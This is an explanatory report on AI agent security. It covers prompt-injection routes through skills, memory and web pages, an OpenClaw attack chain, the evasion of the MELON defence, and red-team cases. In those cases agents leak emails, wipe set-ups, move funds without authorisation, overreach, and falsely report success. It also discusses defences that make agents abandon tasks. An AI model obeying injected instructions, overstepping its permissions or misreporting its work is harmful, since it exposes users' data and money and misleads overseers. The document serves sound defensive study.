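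Such an injection could spread by itself. In Embrace The Red's *AgentHopper*, a research project, a hijacked agent copies the injection into its user's other code projects. When another programmer downloads one of them, that programmer's agent reads the injection and copies it into more projects.

### Skills from strangers

A user who installs a skill wants the agent to follow it. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) found that OpenClaw put a skill's text into the context window with the same authority as the owner's instructions. OpenClaw did not check a digital signature, which could have shown who wrote the skill and whether anyone had altered it.

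In January 2026, Cisco's AI security researchers tested a third-party OpenClaw skill and found that it sent data out and injected instructions without the user's knowledge. They also criticised the skill repository for not vetting submissions adequately.

Suwansathit and colleagues describe another skill, yahoofinance, published on ClawHub, OpenClaw's marketplace. It was presented as a source of stock market data but had no such function. Its instructions included directions for getting a helper program that the finance commands supposedly needed. The agent passed these directions on to the user, who had reason to trust them because they came from their own assistant. Anyone who followed them would have run the attacker's program.

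The agent didn't have to run a harmful command, so OpenClaw's limits on commands offered no protection. A scan of the skill's files wouldn't have found the malicious program either, because the attacker kept it elsewhere. The skill is evidence that someone attempted an attack, but its presence in the marketplace doesn't prove that anyone ran the program.

### Instructions saved in memory

When an agent copies an attacker's instruction into a memory file, the instruction returns in later sessions without any link to the email or web page it came from. Suppose the agent has recorded that the owner wants all invoices copied to a certain address. The agent has no reason to distrust this note, because the owner's real preferences are stored in the same place. An investigator who examines only the session in which the invoices went out would find what looks like the owner's preference and no text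 from a stranger.

A flaw in OpenClaw made this easier. When one session sent a message to another, the platform stored it as though the user had typed it. An attacker who had influenced one session could give instructions to a second, where the memory system might save them as part of the user's history. According to Suwansathit and colleagues, OpenClaw now labels these messages and leaves them out when it builds memory. The label wouldn't help if the agent wrote a malicious note after reading an email.

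The evidence for poisoned memory as a route comes from research. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) lists it among four attacks that security teams demonstrated within about ten days in July 2026.

### Ordinary flaws in OpenClaw

Some attacks on agent platforms exploit flaws in the software around the model instead of deceiving the model itself. Between January 31 and April 15, 2026, OpenClaw received 470 security advisories, which are notices of specific flaws. Suwansathit and colleagues sorted them by the part of the program they affected. The gateway, which checks and routes connections, had 121, and the connections to messaging apps had 119. Another 77 concerned the filter that decides which commands the agent may run. Only 11 concerned the context window, where prompt injection takes effect.

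Injection may account for more than 2% of the danger, because an advisory describes a fault that a programmer can fix. A model's general tendency to follow text it reads isn't that kind of fault, so it may lead to many attacks without producing an advisory.

Missing authentication is a typical example of an ordinary security flaw. One version of OpenClaw gave anyone who could reach the machine over the network full access to the sandbox's screen without a password. In other cases, the program checked the wrong thing. For example, an owner might allow messages only from a colleague whose account ID on the chat service Nextcloud Talk is "alice". OpenClaw also accepted the display name, which users can change, so any other user could change their name to Alice and give the agent orders. Thirteen advisories describe this type of error in different messaging apps.

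The command filter failed because it matched the text of commands. For example, it blocked one dangerous option of a sorting program by its full name, but the program also accepted a shortened name that the filter did not recognise.

OpenClaw's developers have fixed these faults, often by removing a few lines of code. Once the program compares only permanent account IDs, changing a display name no longer works, but no comparable fix exists for prompt injection.

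### How injection and software flaws combine

An injection can give an attacker access to a flaw that they couldn't otherwise reach. Suwansathit and colleagues reconstruct one such chain from OpenClaw's code and the later fixes:

1. The attacker gets the agent to make a tool call that includes the address of the attacker's server.
2. OpenClaw connects to that address without checking it, and sends its access token as part of the connection.
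3. The attacker uses the token to log in to the gateway as the owner, and adds a program to the list of commands that need no approval.
4. OpenClaw can then run the attacker's program with full rights on the owner's machine.

The third step also requires the attacker to reach the gateway, which is easier if the owner has exposed it to the internet. Advisories rated each flaw moderate or high in severity, but together the flaws let an attacker go from a single tool call to control of the computer. Fixing any one of them would have broken this chain, even if the model still followed the injection.

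An ordinary flaw can also give an attacker's text more authority. OpenClaw added descriptive details from Slack channels to its standing instructions, so anyone who could edit those details could insert text that the model received as instructions from the platform.

Some attacks don't need hidden text. Constantin describes an attack by Manifold Security on Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension. The extension runs any of nine built-in tasks when the user clicks, but it did not check that the click was real. Another extension could fake a click and make Claude read the user's Gmail, documents and calendar. If the user had turned on "Act without asking", Claude would do this silently.

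### Demonstrations, attempts and losses

The clearest theft by real attackers involves tools for programmers. Pillar Security describes a campaign against popular GitHub projects in which the attacker was an AI agent. Claude Code refused one injection within 82 seconds, but the attacker also broke into the build systems for Trivy, an Aqua Security program, and stole credentials for publishing code editor extensions. The attacker used these credentials to release a malicious extension that started the coding agents on a programmer's machine with the fewest possible restrictions and prompted them to collect and send out passwords and keys.

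The publishing credentials had been stolen before any of those programmers' agents received the prompt, and the malicious extension could already run code on their machines. For this attacker, the agents were a convenient way to search for secrets after breaking in, and security software might not recognise such a search as malicious. Tenable describes malware with a related purpose. It adds commands to coding agents' settings so that it runs again whenever the programmer starts a session.

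BeatMask, an unsigned blog and therefore a weak source, reports that an attacker released a tampered version of the coding assistant Cline that started OpenClaw on users' machines. The tampered version was downloaded about 4,000 times in eight hours, but the number of victims may be lower because automated systems download packages too.

| Route | What researchers demonstrated | What real attackers attempted | Confirmed loss |
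|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | Four of 26 models paid in Zscaler's test | Scam pages that instruct agents to pay | No payment traced to an agent |
| Instruction files | Forever hijacked Codex and Claude Code | A malicious file on a customer's computer | None; Forever's software stopped it |
| Skills | Cisco found a skill that sent data out | A false finance skill on ClawHub | No victim identified |
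| Memory | A security team poisoned an agent's memory | No criminal case in these reports | None reported |
| Programmers' tools | NVIDIA steered Codex through a package | An extension that used agents to collect secrets | Stolen publishing credentials, taken before the agents' part began |

Few losses have been confirmed, perhaps partly because a hijacked agent acts through its owner's account, which makes the losses hard to notice. In Forever's attack on Claude Code, the thief could use the stolen login token from another computer, and the victim's files would show no damage.

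## How often do agents cause this kind of harm?

Nobody knows how often agents delete the wrong data or carry out an attacker's instructions. Calculating a rate requires both a count of harmful incidents and a measure of total use, such as the number of actions taken or agents in use. For example, 100 reports of wrongly deleted files would mean that one session in a hundred went wrong if agents ran 10,000 sessions in that period, but only one in a million if they ran 100 million.

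Public reports cover only part of the first count. Many users who lose files never post about it, and companies have reasons to keep quiet. Some users don't notice a loss, particularly if the agent tells them the job went well. Some of the losses that are reported may be a person's mistake rather than the agent's. The second count is mostly in the private records of the companies that run the models and platforms.

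### Cyera's 188 cases

Halamish and Tokarev (2026), in *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, reviewed 7,246 public records of AI incidents from September 2023 to May 2026 for the security company Cyera. The records came from the AI Incident Database, the OECD's trackers, the security press and practitioners' own reports. The researchers cleaned and grouped the records with a series of prompts to Claude Opus 4.7, then reviewed the results by hand. They judged 344 cases relevant to companies. In 188 of these, an AI system caused harm without any attacker.

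The 188 cases are 55% of the 344 records, but we can't use that figure to estimate how often agents cause harm, because the collection includes only cases where somebody reported a problem.

Data deletion was the largest type of damage. The review's text and its chart give different figures for it, and for two other types:

| Type of damage | Cases in the text | Cases in the chart |
|---|---|---|
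| Deletion and code destruction | 65 | 69 |
| Service disruption | 30 | 30 |
| Hidden corruption of data or code | 23 | 29 |
| Financial harm | 19 | 10 |
| Total | 137 | 138 |

On either count, deletion makes up about half of the damage. The review also lists 59 cases of access problems and 22 of data exposure, so its categories add up to 218 cases instead of 188. Some cases may belong to two categories, though Halamish and Tokarev don't say so.

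Some of the cases have little in common with a deleted database. In one, a user asked Claude Code to close a single cryptocurrency position, and it also moved about 1,446 USDT, a currency pegged to the dollar, between two of his accounts without authorisation. He still had the money. In another, a Sears customer service chatbot's records were open to the public through a database or API. People had apparently set up the service badly, and the records would have been exposed even if the chatbot had done nothing.

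Halamish and Tokarev found 27 cases from January to November 2025 and a sharp rise from December. They attribute the rise to companies letting agents act unattended. But cases would also rise if more people used equally risky agents. Claude Code's user base, for example, doubled between January and mid-February 2026, according to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026).

Cyera also has a commercial interest in the findings. The review recommends approval before irreversible actions, tighter permissions and controls that work when an agent acts, and Cyera sells controls of this kind. Halamish and Tokarev say the recommended controls would have prevented most of the 344 cases, but report no test of this. They acknowledge that their collection favours dramatic incidents and probably undercounts those that leave no trace.

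### Two surveys of companies

A survey can reach companies that have never reported an incident publicly. For *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026), the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, surveyed 418 IT and security workers online in January 2026, and 65% reported at least one incident in the previous 12 months. Token Security, which sells software for controlling agents' access, paid for the survey and helped write the questionnaire, but the association's own analysts interpreted the answers.

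What counted as an incident is less clear. The Cloud Security Alliance's press release refers to "AI agent-related incidents". Simko (2026), writing for Token Security in *Autonomous, But Not Controlled*, describes the finding as "a security incident involving an AI agent or autonomous workflow". That wording would cover the theft of a password that an agent used, even if the agent had done nothing wrong. Infosecurity Magazine's *Unchecked AI Agents Cause Cybersecurity Incidents at Two Thirds of Firms* makes the stronger claim that companies' use of agents caused the incidents.

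The survey also found that 61% had suffered data exposure, 43% disruption and 35% financial losses, apparently as shares of the organisations that had an incident. If so, about 23% of all respondents (35% of 65%) reported financial losses, and Simko's figure of one in three enterprises would be too high.

Five days before announcing these results, the association announced the results of a similar survey funded by another vendor, Zenity. Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026) reports that 47% of 445 respondents, surveyed in September and November 2025, had experienced a security incident involving an agent in the past year. Random samples of this size would rarely differ by 18 percentage points by chance. Companies may have had more incidents by January, but the surveys may also have worded the question differently or reached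 different kinds of company.

Even if the 65% figure were accurate, we could infer little from it about the risk of a single action. The formula used earlier for broken rules applies here too. If each company's agents take a million independent actions a year, each with a one-in-a-million chance of causing an incident, about 63% of companies will have at least one incident that year. The share is about the same if the agents take 10,000 actions, each with a one-in-10,000 chance. We can't tell these cases apart from the survey results, even though each action is a hundred times as likely to cause an incident in the second case.

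### What people report about OpenClaw

Akhond, Khatun and Uddin classified security concerns about OpenClaw in *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* (October 2026). They started with more than 25,000 Reddit posts from January to July and 358 issues labelled as security-related on the project's GitHub page. Two language models picked out 1,218 of the posts, and the researchers narrowed these to 162 by hand. They also kept 180 of the GitHub issues.

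They then matched each report to the Common Weakness Enumeration, a standard catalogue of software weaknesses. A report could match several entries, so the 342 reports produced 521 matches. Access weaknesses, such as missing passwords or overly broad permissions, made up 35.3% of these. Exposure of sensitive data made up 18.4%, injection 16.7% and unsafe execution 11.7%. Four smaller groups made up the rest.

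These are shares of the weaknesses people described. They don't measure how many users suffered harm, how often attackers succeeded or how much anyone lost. The study counts warnings and actual losses in the same way. One post warned that a malicious email "could" steal data, while another described an agent that got stuck overnight and used about two million tokens in six hours. Akhond and colleagues present their results as a snapshot of reported concerns and did not check whether anyone could exploit each weakness.

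The 16.7% also includes weaknesses other than prompt injection. The most common weakness in that group was poor input checking, which includes ordinary programming errors. The share is still well above the 2% of official OpenClaw advisories that concerned the context window, partly because a worried user can post about any danger. The classification has no separate group for accidental deletion, so a case in which an agent wrongly empties its owner's inbox could appear under access or monitoring, or be missing altogether.

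### A million tool calls

Unlike these reports, Anthropic's February 2026 study estimates what share of agents' actions are irreversible. The company randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls from its public API, which other companies use to run Claude in their software. Claude labeled each call, and 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Of all the calls, about 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, and 73% appeared to involve a person in some way.

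If the labels are right, at most 0.8% of calls, or one in 125, could have done permanent damage, because the other actions can be reversed. The share that did harm is presumably lower, since the irreversible actions include emails to customers, most of which somebody presumably wanted to send. Irreversible actions are probably concentrated in certain jobs, so an agent that answers customers may take many more of them in a day than one that edits code.

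The labels may be wrong in the cases that matter most. Claude had to judge each call from its context, which often lacks the facts that determine whether an action can be undone, such as whether a backup exists. In July 2026, a command that normally just compares two versions of a database emptied a developer's 22 live tables. A model could easily have labelled that command harmless.

Anthropic could not inspect the underlying data by hand because of its privacy rules. When it checked the labels against other data, it found that Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so the 73% is probably too high. The sample also mixes real work with security tests, covers only Anthropic's models and dates from late 2025 and early 2026. Nearly half of the calls were for software engineering, so the sample is a poor guide to how agents handle email or household documents.

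People were also less involved in harder tasks. They had some part in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but only 67% on the most complex. An average over all calls can therefore hide a riskier group of long, ambitious jobs with little supervision.

### Tests that count every attempt

Developers can also measure overreach directly by giving an agent many tasks and counting how often it exceeds its limits. In OpenAI's test, which used difficult or impossible tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 48% and GPT-6 Astra scored zero. The test is useful for comparing the two models, but its tasks are much more likely to provoke overreach than ordinary ones.

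To estimate a rate for ordinary work, a developer would also need to know how often real tasks are blocked in this way. If one task in 200 were blocked, an agent with a 48% score would overreach in about 0.24% of all tasks, assuming it stayed within its limits on the rest. Anthropic's study gives only a rough idea of how common such obstacles are. When Claude Code stopped on its own, 12% of the stops were to ask for missing credentials or access. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database faced a similar obstacle and searched for a token instead of asking.

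An agent that scores zero may still overreach. If it gets through *n* independent runs without overreach, its true rate could be as high as about 3/*n*, at the usual 95% confidence level. After 100 clean runs, for example, it might still overreach in up to about 3% of cases. An owner therefore can't learn much about rare failures by trying an agent on a few folders.

### Agents of Chaos

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) invited twenty AI researchers to spend two weeks talking to six OpenClaw agents and trying to make them fail. Four agents ran on the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. The agents had email accounts, lasting memory and access to Discord, a chat service. Each ran on its own virtual machine, where it could use the command line without restriction and rewrite its own instructions.

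In the case closest to accidental deletion, a researcher asked an agent called Ash, which belonged to someone else, to keep a made-up password secret. She then asked it to delete the email containing the password, but Ash had no tool for deleting email. She kept pressing, and it eventually proposed resetting the whole email account. After she had approved this more than once, Ash wiped its local email set-up, which its owner had to reinstall. Ash reported that the secret was gone, but the owner could still see the email on the provider's website.

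In a second case, another researcher persuaded Ash to hand over a list of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to him. He had claimed to be in a hurry and accused the agent of breaching his privacy. When he asked for the contents, Ash gave him the text of nine emails that didn't involve him.

Another agent, Jarvis, managed the mailbox of a fictional owner. It refused a direct request for the Social Security number in an email, but when the researcher asked for the email itself, it disclosed the full text, including the number and bank details. Jarvis seems to have reacted to the word "SSN" in the request without checking the email for one.

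Shapira and colleagues report at least ten significant security breaches and describe eleven cases in detail. They also describe five attempts that the agents resisted, including a request to help forge an email. These counts can't be used to calculate how often attacks succeed, because the researchers chose the cases to illustrate different kinds of failure, included only some of the unsuccessful attempts, and didn't count all the attempts they made. They state that they wanted to show that the weaknesses exist, which takes only one example, and did not try to estimate failure rates.

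Their conditions were also unusual. Most users don't have twenty experts trying to trick their agent, and many give it narrower permissions. But these agents had their own machines and test accounts, whereas a personal assistant may have access to its owner's real files and bank account. In several cases, agents including Ash reported success when the task had failed. Ordinary users who believe such a report have no reason to complain, so these failures won't appear in incident databases.

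### How rare, and how bad?

The evidence suggests that individual agent actions rarely cause permanent damage, but that a company with many agents has a fair chance of having some kind of incident within a year. It doesn't support a more precise estimate of either risk.

Public reports are more useful for judging severity, because one well-documented case can show how bad a loss can be. An agent can delete a live database in seconds, and at PocketOS this disrupted the company and its customers for days. But the harm depends heavily on whether anyone can restore the data, which counts of deletions often leave out. Halamish and Tokarev write in their review that the PocketOS agent deleted the company's backups, but they don't mention that Railway had recovered the data a month before the review came out.

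Platform companies could improve the estimates without waiting for users to complain by counting how many delete commands their agents run and how often users restore the files soon afterwards. Restoring a file doesn't always mean the agent made a mistake, but a sudden rise in restored files after a new model's release would be a useful warning. Anthropic can follow whole sessions in Claude Code, but it has no reliable way to connect separate API calls into sessions, so it can't see how a series of harmless-looking calls ends.

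Many companies could not supply this information about their own agents. In a survey reported by TechInformed, 46% could not easily produce a complete record of what a particular agent had done in the previous 30 days.

Researchers could also run agents on ordinary jobs, using copies of realistic inboxes and folders, and compare the contents before and after. They would need about 30,000 jobs without a wrongful deletion to show with 95% confidence that an agent wrongly deletes something in fewer than one job in 10,000. Giving a smaller set of the same jobs to people with the same permissions would begin to show whether agents make these mistakes more often than people do, a question Amazon left open when it called its AI tool's involvement a coincidence. People rarely make such mistakes, though, so the human comparison might need thousands of jobs too.

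## Can models be trained to ignore injected instructions?

Prompt injections are easier to study than accidental deletions, which are hard to count partly because nobody can produce realistic ones on demand. Researchers can write thousands of injections, give them to an agent and record how often it does what the attacker wanted. Developers also train their models on the attacks that work. Another defence leaves the model unchanged and adds a classifier, a separate program that screens text for injections.

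### Ranking the sources of instructions

In *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), OpenAI researchers compared the language models of the time to an operating system that runs every program with full control of the machine. Real operating systems give programs different levels of privilege, and the researchers proposed doing the same for instructions, so that a model follows the more privileged source when two instructions conflict.

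Developers train models to ignore injected instructions using invented examples of conflicting instructions. For example, a user might ask for a summary of an email that contains an order to forward it to a stranger. Training makes the model more likely to summarise the email and ignore the order. OpenAI's researchers trained GPT-3.5 with three levels of privilege, according to *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026). That paper's newer method has five levels and gives heavier penalties for serious violations, such as letting a tool's output override the platform's safety rules.

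Models also learn the ranking from ordinary training data. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that models in recorded conversations nearly always obey the developer's instructions, so a new model learns to trust text that carries the developer's label. Attackers can exploit this by forging the label. In the ChatInject attack, they put fake markers in a tool result so that the text seems to come from a more privileged source.

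A platform can also mislabel text by accident, as OpenClaw did when it put details from Slack channels into its standing instructions. Training the model to rank instructions better would only have made it obey that text more reliably.

### Screening what the agent reads

A typical classifier is a small language model trained on harmless text and known injections. It labels each email, web page or tool result as safe or unsafe, and the platform withholds anything labeled unsafe. A company can add a classifier to an existing agent without retraining the main model.

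But a harmful instruction can look like routine office business. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes an injected note that got past one classifier. The note claimed that a new company policy required anyone who rescheduled a calendar event to delete a certain file from the cloud drive. A real company could have such a policy, and a classifier strict enough to block the note would also block many legitimate messages.

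### How AgentDojo scores an agent

Researchers often measure resistance to injected instructions with AgentDojo, a test in which an agent works in a simulated office, bank, travel service or Slack workspace. The paper *AgentDojo* (2024) introduced the test with 97 realistic user tasks and 629 security test cases. Each security case combines a user's task with an attacker's. For example, the user might ask for a summary of unread emails, while one of the emails contains planted instructions to send calendar events to an outside server.

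After the agent finishes, a program checks the simulated accounts for changes, such as a sent email or a transfer of money. According to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), this avoids relying on a language model to judge the result.

The test measures the attack success rate, which is the share of cases in which the agent carries out the attacker's task. It also measures how many user tasks the agent completes, with and without an attack. Both completion scores are needed because an agent that did nothing would have an attack success rate of zero.

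The easiest way to test an agent is with fixed attacks written in advance. An adaptive attacker sees how the agent responds and rewrites the injection until it works or the attempts run out. Criminals can do this by practising on their own copy of a product before they attack anyone else's.

### Twelve defences against adaptive attacks

Nasr and colleagues, who included researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, used adaptive attacks to test 12 published defences. Most of the defences' developers had reported attack success rates near zero. Two of the defences were mainly for jailbreaks, in which the user is the attacker, and the others were for prompt injection.

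The researchers chose among four methods of attack for each defence. The first uses the model's internal calculations to estimate which wording changes would make an injection more effective. In the second, a language model proposes injections and learns from their scores through reinforcement learning. The third is a search that keeps the most successful injections and uses a language model to vary them. For the fourth, the researchers held an online competition in which more than 500 people tried to break the defences by hand.

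| Defence | How it works | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the untrusted text so that the model can tell it apart from instructions | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model to prefer responses that ignore injections | 96% |
| Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Classifiers | Above 90% |
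| PIGuard | Classifier | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the agent again with a different request and compares its tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the defence |

Against AgentDojo's fixed attacks, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching had let through as few as 1%. MetaSecAlign's developers had reported 2% on the same test.

The attack on MELON shows how an attacker adapts to a defence. MELON runs the agent normally, then runs it again with only a request to summarise what its tools returned. If the agent makes the same tool call both times, the call probably came from an injection, because the user's request was absent from the second run. The attackers added a note telling any system that was only summarising the file to disregard the earlier instructions. The agent then made the harmful call in the first run but not in the second, so MELON did not flag it.

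These results refute the original claims, but an owner can't use them to estimate how likely an attack is to succeed. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers ample computing power and did not study how much effort the attackers needed to beat each defence. In the classifier tests, the attackers also saw how confident the classifier was about each attempt, which a stranger sending email normally wouldn't. Still, *AutoPI* (2026) cites a separate study in which adaptive attackers with access to the model's internals succeeded more than 50% of the time against each of the eight agent defences tested.

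### What Anthropic and OpenAI report

Anthropic publishes prompt injection results in its system cards, the long reports that accompany new models. VentureBeat reports the results for Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a passage on Opus 5 that also compares it with other companies' models, using a test from the security firm Gray Swan. OpenAI reports its figure for GPT-5.6 Sol in *GPT-Red* (2026).

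| Model | Setting | Attempts | Safeguards | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Restricted coding environment | 200 | Off | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a graphical interface | 1 | Off | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a graphical interface | 200 | Off | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a graphical interface | 200 | On | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding, adaptive attacker | 1 | Off | 7.03% |
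| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding, adaptive attacker | 1 | On | 2.09% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's test | 1 | Not specified | 0.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's test | 15 | Not specified | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan's test | 15 | Not specified | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's direct injections | 1 (average) | Not specified | 0.05% |

A model's resistance to injection depends heavily on the setting. Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in one environment but failed against most attackers who kept trying in another. The higher coding figure for Opus 4.8 may reflect harder attacks or a harder environment rather than a weaker model.

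Without Anthropic's safeguards, Opus 4.8 was much worse at resisting injected instructions in a browser than in coding. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks on Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, but it doesn't give the number of attempts per scenario or the safeguard setting. If each scenario counts as one independent trial, the true attack success rate could still be as high as about 2.3% (the 95% upper bound, estimated as 3/129).

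Opus 5.5 matched or outperformed Opus 5 on every injection test in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, released in September. Anthropic adds that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow some kinds of malicious instructions.

#### Why GPT-5.6 Sol has two very different scores

OpenAI trained an attacking model, GPT-Red, at the same time as a group of defending models. GPT-Red earned a reward when an injection worked, and the defenders earned one when they resisted it and finished their original task. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find new attacks. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's injections to train GPT-5.6.

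In scenarios separate from its training, GPT-Red broke GPT-5.1 84% of the time, compared with 13% for human testers. Nine months earlier, Nasr and colleagues had found the reverse. On a selection of their scenarios, people collectively succeeded every time, while the automated search succeeded 69% of the time. The tests differ, but it is no longer safe to assume that skilled people are the strongest attackers.

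OpenAI measured the 0.05% failure rate in environments outside GPT-Red's training, but it had already trained GPT-5.6 Sol on GPT-Red's injections. Gray Swan's test used other attacks and counted a scenario as a failure if any of 15 attempts worked. It also tested indirect injections, whereas the 0.05% is for direct ones. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol scores above 97% on several indirect tests involving browsers and developer tools. For an agent that reads strangers' email, Gray Swan's 20% is the more relevant figure, though it appears in the system card of an OpenAI competitor.

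### One attempt and a hundred

PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* reports that a 1% success rate in Anthropic's tests, against an adaptive attacker, represents a meaningful risk and not a solved problem. The formula used earlier for broken rules shows why. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%.

Real attempts are not independent. Where a test gives success rates for both a single attempt and a series, we can compare the measured rate for the series with the formula's result. The Opus 4.5 figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and the Opus 4.6 row shows that model's graphical interface test with safeguards off.

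| Model | Success at one attempt | Attempts | Expected if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 200 | Almost 100% | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3% | 2.0% |

The measured rates are lower because some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. In an extreme case, attacks might always work in one scenario out of 100 and never work in the other 99. The average success rate would then be 1% after one attempt and still 1% after 100 attempts. More generally, 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n* rises more and more slowly as *p* increases, so its average over easy and hard scenarios can't exceed its value at the average *p*.

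An attacker who learns from failures has the opposite effect and raises the success rate, because later attempts improve on earlier ones. The table already includes some of this effect where the attackers could adapt, but a more patient or skilful attacker could succeed more often.

Attempts on different users aren't independent either, so an injection that works once will probably work on other people who use the same model and platform in a similar way. An attacker can make the failed attempts in private and send only the successful version to thousands of inboxes. OpenAI used GPT-Red in this way against an agent that ran a vending machine in the company's office. GPT-Red tested its attacks on a simulation, then got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50 and cancel another customer's order.

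### Why more attacks may not make better training

OpenAI's approach depends on generating large numbers of successful attacks. In *PIPETTE*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a larger collection gives a better defence. They ran two published attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, on 560 practice tasks. Against Qwen3-4B, a small open model, PISmith succeeded on 69% of the tasks and yielded 7,132 working injections, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33% and yielded 4,282.

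The researchers then trained copies of Qwen3-4B and a second small model, Llama-8B, on each collection. They used either reinforcement learning or imitation, in which the model learns to copy correct actions. They tested each trained model against three unfamiliar attacks on 40 AgentDojo tasks and recorded its worst result.

| Model and training method | Hijacked after training on RL-Hammer's attacks | Hijacked after training on PISmith's attacks |
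|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 of 40 | 19 of 40 |
| Llama-8B, reinforcement learning | 10 of 40 | 11 of 40 |
| Llama-8B, imitation | 6 of 40 | 8 of 40 |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 6 of 40 | 5 of 40 |

Training on PISmith's larger collection of attacks gave the weaker defence in three of the four set-ups. He et al. attribute this partly to repetition. Once an attack tool finds a trick that works, such as claiming that the user's task is already complete, it earns the most reward by using that trick everywhere. Both tools have features meant to encourage variety, but these measure differences in wording, so RL-Hammer could satisfy its check by changing capitalisation or adding irrelevant text. A model trained on thousands of versions of one trick may learn to resist little else.

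The hijacking results are weak evidence for this explanation. Two of the three differences are only one or two tasks, and on Llama-8B, PISmith's collection was only slightly larger than RL-Hammer's (1,783 injections to 1,671). On Qwen3-4B, PISmith's collection was much larger, but one training method did eight tasks better with the smaller collection, while the other did one task better with the larger collection.

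The researchers also measured variety directly, and the result further supports the explanation. They sorted the attacks by technique and checked how well the techniques found so far accounted for unfamiliar attacks. For both tools, this score stopped improving early, even as the collections grew. But a language model did the grading, and nobody has compared its judgements with a person's. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) identifies the same risk, that an attacker rewarded only for success can keep rewriting one trick.

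OpenAI's method may be less prone to repeating the same attacks because GPT-Red's opponents kept learning, so old attacks stopped earning rewards. PISmith and RL-Hammer attacked a fixed model.

#### PIPETTE's results

He and colleagues built PIPETTE, a system that rewards varied attacks. The attack tool receives an extra reward if an injection works and its technique is new to the collection. The defending model then trains on these attacks and learns to reason, before each action, about whether the action serves the user's request.

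Fixed attacks succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average against each of the two small models, according to Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*. Adaptive attackers had about 250 attempts at each of the 40 tasks and succeeded on at most 10% of the tasks against any of the three models tested this way. Against one of them, GPT-OSS-20B, a single attack method succeeded on four tasks.

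The researchers chose those 40 tasks because simple attacks had already succeeded on them against an unprotected Qwen3-4B, which made the test harder than a random selection would have. But they used small language models to write and judge the injections in the adaptive attacks, and they acknowledge that an attacker with more resources might succeed more often. The defended models were also small, with 4 billion to 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), so the results may not carry over to the much larger models behind commercial agents.

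### Defences that abandon the user's task

A chatbot can refuse a harmful request, but an agent that finds an injection in an email still has to read the rest of the email and finish the user's work. If it stops, it blocks the attack but leaves that work unfinished.

He et al. describe a common scoring rule for reinforcement learning that gives an agent 1 point if it completes the user's task and ignores the injection, and 0 otherwise. An agent that ignores the injection but then gives up on the task gets the same score as one that obeys the attacker, so the score doesn't show which part of the agent's behaviour was wrong.

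Imitation training can do more damage to performance on ordinary tasks. The model learns from recordings of correct work but gets no feedback on its own mistakes, and it may start refusing whenever a document contains anything that sounds like a command. After imitation training on RL-Hammer's attacks, Llama-8B completed 15% of ordinary tasks with no attack under way, down from 40%. PIPETTE evaluates smaller pieces of the model's output, so its training can discourage the part that followed an injection and keep the part that served the user. After PIPETTE training, Qwen3-4B completed 65% of ordinary tasks, up from 62%.

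Classifiers can have a similar drawback. PromptGuard discards the whole email or document it flags, including information the agent needs. In one test on Qwen3-4B, it blocked slightly more attacks than PIPETTE, but the agent completed only 16% of the user's tasks, compared with 58% under PIPETTE.

A defence that makes an agent abandon tasks easily also gives attackers a new way to block its work. Someone could stop a company's agent from processing invoices just by sending it suspicious text. In Khodayari and colleagues' survey of injections on the web, the most common aim was to spoil an agent's output, so some site owners already want roughly this result.

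OpenAI says that its training did not affect GPT-5.6's ordinary abilities and that it also tested for unnecessary refusals. That is the right comparison to make, but the company's announcement does not include enough detail for outsiders to check it.

### Whether the problem can be solved

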